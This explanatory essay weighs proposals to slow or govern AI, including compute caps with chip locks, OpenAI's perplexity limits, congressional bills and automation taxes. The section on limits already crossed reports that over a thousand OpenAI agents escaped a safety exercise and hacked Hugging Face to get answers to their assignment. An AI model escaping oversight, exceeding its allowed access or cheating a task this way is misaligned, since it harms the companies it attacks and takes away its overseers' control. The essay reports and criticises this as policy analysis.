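Aguirre would cap training a model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. He would also cap a running system at 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He estimates that this is enough for about 33,000 copies of the original GPT-4 to work at the speed of human thought, but only enough for one copy of o3 to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person.

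Computing power is easier to check than generality. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The chips could contain a lock that needs a new licence after a certain amount of work, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next licence. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. If it answers a signal from a monitoring station within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

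The caps would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap three years from now would match one trained with 16 times the cap today. He accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the cap, and that cheaper chips would bring ever smaller clusters of computers under the rules. He also doubts that a cap this high would prevent AI from disrupting society, so he adds the tiers and liability.

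Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Ordinary liability would apply if they showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing power allowed. Executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. The risk of prison could deter them even if their company couldn't pay for the harm it might do.

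### Why tools may lose to agents

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which helps people without replacing them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained a similar idea in 2011 using Google Maps. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would also do the driving.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in any competition between them. One reason is that people are slow. Suppose software takes nine minutes to prepare a sales quote and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Letting the software send the quote itself saves a tenth of the time. If better AI later prepares the quote in 54 seconds, the manager accounts for more than half of the time, so the company gains more by removing the manager as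 the AI improves.

People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that acting makes AI better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, look something up or spend longer on a hard question. It can also choose only to answer, as a tool does, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

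That principle leaves out the cost of mistakes. An agent that accidentally promises a customer a 90% discount could wipe out the company's savings from removing the manager. Speed also matters more in some markets than in others, since a customer buying a $2 million machine will wait for someone to read the contract, while one comparing phone plans may not. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

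The argument is a serious problem for a company or country that limits itself to tools when its competitors do not, but much less of a problem for a rule that covers every competitor, including foreign companies that sell in the country.

### A line that companies have partly crossed

Companies already sell agents, such as Devin, that are much like the ones Aguirre wants to restrict. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says developers make AI more like an agent because their users want it. Autonomy has also caused trouble. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

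A government that applied tier 3 to existing products would have to take some of them off the market until their developers had made a safety case, and customers would object. If it exempted existing products, firms could keep using them to automate tasks, so the limit would mainly protect people whose tasks AI can't yet do.

Generality is also hard to define. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't say how many. If an AI sales agent writes emails, reads contracts, forecasts demand and negotiates prices, a regulator could count four tasks where the company's lawyers could count one.

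*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model's generality makes it a poor target for regulation. The same model can screen tenants, with a risk of discrimination; write children's stories, with a risk of unsuitable content; and produce computer code, with a risk of security flaws. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it, which reveal little about the dangers. General models are also harder to test. An evaluator can test a system that predicts loan defaults by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did, but no single test shows whether a general model works. The paper recommends that laws target uses and their effects, and rely on technical measures sparingly.

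This is convincing for harms that depend on how people use a model, such as a biased decision about a tenant, but less so for harms that come from generality itself. A rule for one trade does little to help displaced workers if AI is also taking over neighbouring trades. Agents that escape and hack other companies are dangerous whatever task their developer gave them.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

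In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would not pass a limit until they were good enough at monitoring what their models do. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the later stages of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in three has a perplexity of 3.

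Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, used the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where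 the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each developer also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare the results.

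OpenAI's history supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's perplexity score would have allowed most of the progress in between.

A limit on perplexity could still slow developers down. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading developers' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take almost two years under the limit. It would take less time if developers moved their spare computing power into reinforcement learning.

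Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators from several organizations about as much access as the company's own risk staff have. The evaluators would track how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would be harder to game than loss alone, but also harder to turn into a limit that every developer understands in the same way.

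### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so.

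The word "match" makes this definition much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. In Aguirre's classification, OpenAI's o1 already performed at about the level of an average person. Reason criticized the bill on similar grounds in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Reason reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

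Members of Congress had also put forward three less drastic proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

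The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. That would give workers and regulators more time to adapt without permanently capping capabilities, but officials would need a way to measure capability and would face the problems Kaplan describes. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If developers keep improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they will make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in three years at the earlier pace.

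### What a defector would gain

| Proposal | Who must agree | How anyone would check | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | The United States and China first, then other countries with advanced chips | Locks and location checks in chips, and reports to an international agency | A more powerful model, if it can find enough unmonitored chips |
| OpenAI's limits | Every leading developer | Not specified | A better model to sell and to use in its own research |
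| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and the president, then other countries | A new US agency would monitor advanced systems | A US company risks dissolution and its staff up to 20 years in prison, but a foreign rival could take the lead |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Congress and the president | Government evaluators inside AI companies | A foreign rival could catch up or pull ahead |

A penalty deters cheating only if somebody is likely to notice. For example, if breaking a limit is worth $10 billion to a developer and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $50 billion. If nobody checks, no fine is large enough. The threat of prison may work even when detection is less likely, because engineers can refuse to take a risk that their company would accept.

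Inspections might be enough without heavy penalties if developers would prefer to stop together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Aguirre's plan allows for a similar condition, since the United States would pause first but could lift its pause if other countries didn't follow.

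Aguirre argues that a country would gain nothing by breaking the caps to build superintelligence, because it couldn't control the result. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed this, each would have reason to hold back regardless of what the other did. But the argument applies only to AI far beyond human ability. An agent that runs a sales department or steers a drone can be very useful to its owner long before anyone loses control of it. A country that gave up such agents would lose those benefits, so it would need much better evidence that its rivals had given them up too.

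## Taxes on automation and the alternatives to them

A tax on automation lets firms keep automating, whereas a cap forbids some AI systems outright. The tax makes each automated task more expensive, so firms stop automating the tasks that save them the least money. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, sets the charge equal to the harm that one more automated task does to others.

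### What the tax does to a firm's choice

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven firms, automating one task reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.35, but the firm that automates bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. If that firm has already automated 35% of its tasks, automating the next one saves it 0.70 in labour and costs 0.35 to integrate. After subtracting its lost sales, the firm gains 0.30, so it automates the task, and its six rivals together lose 0.30 in sales.

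A tax of 0.30 per automated task removes the firm's incentive to automate more than 35% of its tasks, which is the cooperative optimum. Without the tax, it would automate 65%. The general formula for the tax rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task and N is the number of firms. The rate equals the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms, so it is zero for a firm with no rivals.

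In the example, this tax doubles the price of having AI do a task, from 0.30 to 0.60. It raises 0.105 per task-position, while the firms gain only 0.061 from automating 35% of their tasks. If the government kept all the money, the firms would be worse off than with no tax. They would be as well off as with no tax if it returned a little over half of the money as a fixed payment that doesn't depend on how much each firm automates.

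A tax set at the wrong rate could still do some good. A tax of 0.15 would cut automation to 50% and remove three-quarters of the firms' loss, because it stops the tasks that gain a firm the least but cost its rivals as much as any others. But a tax of 0.60 would cut automation to 5%, leaving combined profit as low as it would be with no tax.

The formula gives a tax rate that is too low when AI also produces more than the worker it replaces, because firms then automate partly to take customers from one another. If AI produces 20% more per task, a tax of 0.30 lowers automation from 89% to about 61%. Lowering it to 35% would take a tax of about 0.59. That tax would also deprive customers of some of the extra output, a loss that the firms' combined profit doesn't include.

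### Basic income, profit taxes, profit-sharing and retraining

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only the tax fully corrects the problem. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Share of tasks automated | Cooperative optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits at any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% |
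| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises the share of lost wages replaced from 30% to 70% | 68% | 55% |

A basic income is a fixed payment, so it doesn't change how much a firm gains from automating. It could even lead to slightly more automation if higher sales attracted new firms. With ten firms instead of seven, the automated share would be 66.5%.

A 25% tax on profits takes a quarter of whatever a firm gains from automating, but the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Real profit taxes are less neutral because they often let firms deduct the cost of machines early.

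Profit-sharing helps a little because workers spend some of the money on the firms' product. But those sales are spread across all seven firms, so a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets only about seven cents back. No firm would share profits voluntarily, and even if the law made firms hand over all their profits, they would still automate 61% of their tasks.

Retraining reduces the harm itself. If displaced workers recover 70% of their wages, the right tax falls from 0.30 to 0.13. Revenue from the tax could pay for the retraining, which would then lower the tax needed. But the model assumes that retraining works. A programme that left its graduates without better jobs would not change the figures in the table.

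Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that severance pay narrows the gap without closing it, but this result depends on their accounting. If firms must pay 0.21 to each worker they displace, they automate 45.5% of their tasks. They would automate the same share if they paid the 0.21 as a tax and the government gave the money to the same workers, and 0.21 is the right rate for such a tax by the model's formula.

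Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach different conclusions about the two policies because they count severance, but not the tax, as a cost when they calculate the cooperative optimum. Counting severance lowers the optimum to 24.5%. If they had counted the 0.30 tax as well, the optimum would have fallen to 5% and the tax would have failed too. They were considering severance that workers negotiate, and workers have no reason to negotiate over the sales that rival firms lose, a weakness that a payment set by law wouldn't have.

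The claim that only a tax works is therefore too strong even within the model, which covers just one problem. According to the paper itself, the tax is justified only where lower interest rates can't restore the lost spending. The paper also says that basic income isn't meant to be judged on this test alone, since it raises living standards even if firms automate as much as ever.

Their advice reverses if AI becomes so cheap that automating everything maximizes combined profit, because there is then no excess automation for a tax to correct. In that case, they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits, although neither policy reduced automation in the earlier case.

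### Why other economists propose much smaller taxes

Most earlier research on robot taxes focused on reducing inequality and arrived at rates of a few percent. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into those with routine jobs, which robots can do, and those with non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. In its model, the government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are.

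Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and a clerk $20. If the government gives extra money to people who earn $800 a week, a clerk's full-time pay, the engineer can qualify by working only one day, so generous support for clerks becomes expensive. A tax on robots raises demand for clerks and lowers demand for engineers. If the clerk's wage rose to $25 and the engineer's fell to $80, the engineer would need 12.5 hours to earn what the clerk earns in a full week. Fewer engineers would then cut their hours to qualify, so the government could afford to support clerks better.

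In the 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. Older clerks and other routine workers chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can't change it, so helping them doesn't affect anyone's choice of career. Young people can still choose, and a promise to protect routine jobs would encourage them to train for work that is disappearing. The government would find it hard to keep to this plan, because in every later decade there would again be routine workers it could help by taxing robots.

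*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reaches a similar figure with a different method. It makes few assumptions about how robots and people work together, and uses estimates of how robots changed American wages at different income levels between 1990 and 2007. Its main estimate of the best tax is 4.28%, and other assumptions give 3.8% to 6.4%. MIT News' *Should we tax robots?* reports the study's range as 1% to 3.7%.

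The best tax rate on machines is low mainly because income taxes can already redistribute. In Costinot and Werning's numerical example, a government that also sets income taxes well would tax machines at 0% to 5.4%, depending on how much it cares about the poorest. If it can't change its income tax, the best policy ranges from an 11% subsidy to a 126% tax. Even then, taxing machines achieves far less than reforming the income tax would.

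They also find that the best tax can fall as robots get cheaper, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot has less effect on the gap between high and low wages.

In the layoff example, a 5% tax on AI would lower automation only from 65% to 63.5%. The models' results differ so much because they count different harms. In the robot studies, displaced workers can find other work at some wage, and the tax only has to narrow the gap in pay. In the layoff example, 70% of displaced workers' wages disappear, and workers would have spent half of that lost income on the firms' product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose those figures for illustration. Costinot and Werning based their rate on wage data, but the data are from before modern AI.

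*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) notes that earlier automation increased inequality between routine and non-routine workers, while AI seems to be reducing it. That weakens the usual argument for a robot tax. In its model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people with cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones, which the paper suggests could happen soon.

### What a government could tax

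A tax inspector would need a definition of an automated task, which none of these models requires. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some scholars consider robot taxes hard to define, administer and justify, and instead examines separate taxes for different harms.

| Target | What officials would measure | How firms could avoid it | Effect on augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Machines that meet a legal definition | Redesign the machine or use software | Also discourages robots that help workers |
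| Displaced workers | Layoffs that automation caused | Give another reason, or stop hiring | None unless it leads to layoffs |
| Computing power | Operations that chips perform | Use more efficient models, or chips abroad | Discourages it equally |
| AI output | Text that models read and write | Under-report it, or run a private model | Discourages it equally |
| Tax breaks for machines | Investment that firms already report | Rent instead of buying | Discourages it equally |

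A charge for each displaced worker most directly targets the harm in the layoff model, but it relies on firms to say why they cut jobs. In 2025, New York began asking employers to disclose when AI or automation had caused a mass layoff. By October, none had done so, according to Bloomberg Government, though the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 17,000 job losses nationwide that employers attributed to AI or automation in the first nine months of that year. Firms that don't disclose these layoffs now are unlikely to start if they would be charged for them. The charge also wouldn't apply to a new company that never employed anyone, even if it took all its customers from a firm with a large staff.

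Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more hopeful, because a tax authority can demand payroll records and AI invoices that rival firms never see. The authority could tell from those records that a company had spent more on AI and less on wages, but not whether the AI had taken over the departed workers' tasks or the company had lost a client.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Developers already bill for tokens, so a 10% tax would add ten cents to each dollar billed. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token count against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model.

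Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that neither the outside check nor the standard rate works yet. A developer can divide the same text into tokens in several ways and report the smallest number, or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning. A company that runs a free model on its own computers has no supplier to report its token use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

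They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power because a more efficient model may need half as many operations to write the same code. A tax on computing would then fall by half, although the code replaces just as much work. But a token tax avoids this problem only if it charges a fixed amount per token. They propose a percentage of the price instead, so their tax would also fall if competition led providers to pass the savings on to customers.

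The rate of any tax on AI's price would have to rise as the price falls, because the harm depends on the wages that workers lose and not on what the AI costs. A tax of 0.30 per task is 100% of the price when AI does the task for 0.30, but it would be 1,000% if the cost fell to 0.03.

Irwin and colleagues exempt businesses that buy AI to produce something else, to avoid distorting investment. This is the more serious limitation, because a bank that replaced its support desk with AI would pay little or nothing. The tax would fall mostly on people who buy AI for their own use, so it would be a poor way to slow automation, though it might still raise money.

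People disagree about whether governments will need that money. Bill Gates has argued that taxes on robots should replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation increases total tax revenue, so there is no overall loss to replace. Irwin and colleagues worry that AI companies will record their profits in countries with low taxes, a possibility the model leaves out. A government that can't tax those profits has a good reason to tax sales to its own residents.

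Ending tax breaks for machines would be the easiest of these policies to administer, since firms already report their investments. It could do little more than remove the tax advantage machines now have over workers, and it would make hospital scanners more expensive as well as robots that replace workers.

A wage subsidy would not require a definition of automation. In the layoff example, paying firms 0.30 for each task still done by a person has the same effect on their choice as taxing each automated task by 0.30. Officials would need only payroll records, and a firm that used AI to help its staff would keep the subsidy. But the subsidy would cost the government 0.195 per task-position, whereas the tax would raise 0.105. Firms would also collect the subsidy for many jobs they were never going to automate.

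### When the work can move abroad

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 to process a claim. AI could do it for $3, plus a $3 automation tax. A foreign supplier offers to process claims with AI for $4 each. The insurer sends the work abroad, the clerk loses the job anyway, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax in one country could push automation offshore. They suggest international agreement or a border adjustment, which applies the same tax to imports. A $3 charge would raise the foreign supplier's price from $4 to $7, so it would be cheaper for the insurer to automate at home for $6.

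Carbon policy already uses such charges on imports, but inspectors can measure the fuel that a steel mill burns. An insurance claim processed by a clerk in Manila looks the same as one processed by software there, and the supplier would have a strong incentive to say a clerk did the work. Charging all imported services would avoid that problem, but it would also tax the work of people abroad. Exporters would need refunds as well. If India taxed automation by its IT suppliers without refunding the tax on foreign contracts, clients could switch to suppliers in countries without the tax.

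Irwin and colleagues would charge their tax where the customer is, so a developer couldn't escape it by moving its servers. That works when a person in Greece uses a chatbot hosted in Virginia, but not when an insurer outsources its claims to a supplier in Manila, because the supplier buys the tokens and the insurer receives only the finished claim.

A small country may also face retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because many of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. Acting together would also reduce leakage, but only between members.

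### What governments have done

South Korea reduced the incentives it gave firms to install robots, a change often mistakenly called a robot tax. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but didn't enact one, according to MIT News.

A New York proposal would have taxed businesses that automate jobs, Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025. Few state proposals on AI and job losses had become law by then. Those that had passed included grants for AI training in Utah and Ohio. The Trump administration was encouraging states to train workers and had threatened to cut funding to states whose AI rules might hold back innovation.

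The same month, Democratic staff of the US Senate's labor committee warned that AI could put up to 100 million Americans out of work within ten years. They called for stronger worker protections, easier unionization and more employee ownership. Employee ownership would give workers some of the gains from automation, but it does little to slow automation in the layoff model.

Bills pending in New Jersey would have rewarded businesses for hiring workers displaced by automation. A firm that automates would pay nothing under such a law, so it would have no reason to change its plans. But if displaced workers found good jobs sooner, they would lose less income and other firms would lose fewer sales. To administer the law, officials would only have to verify that a business had hired someone.
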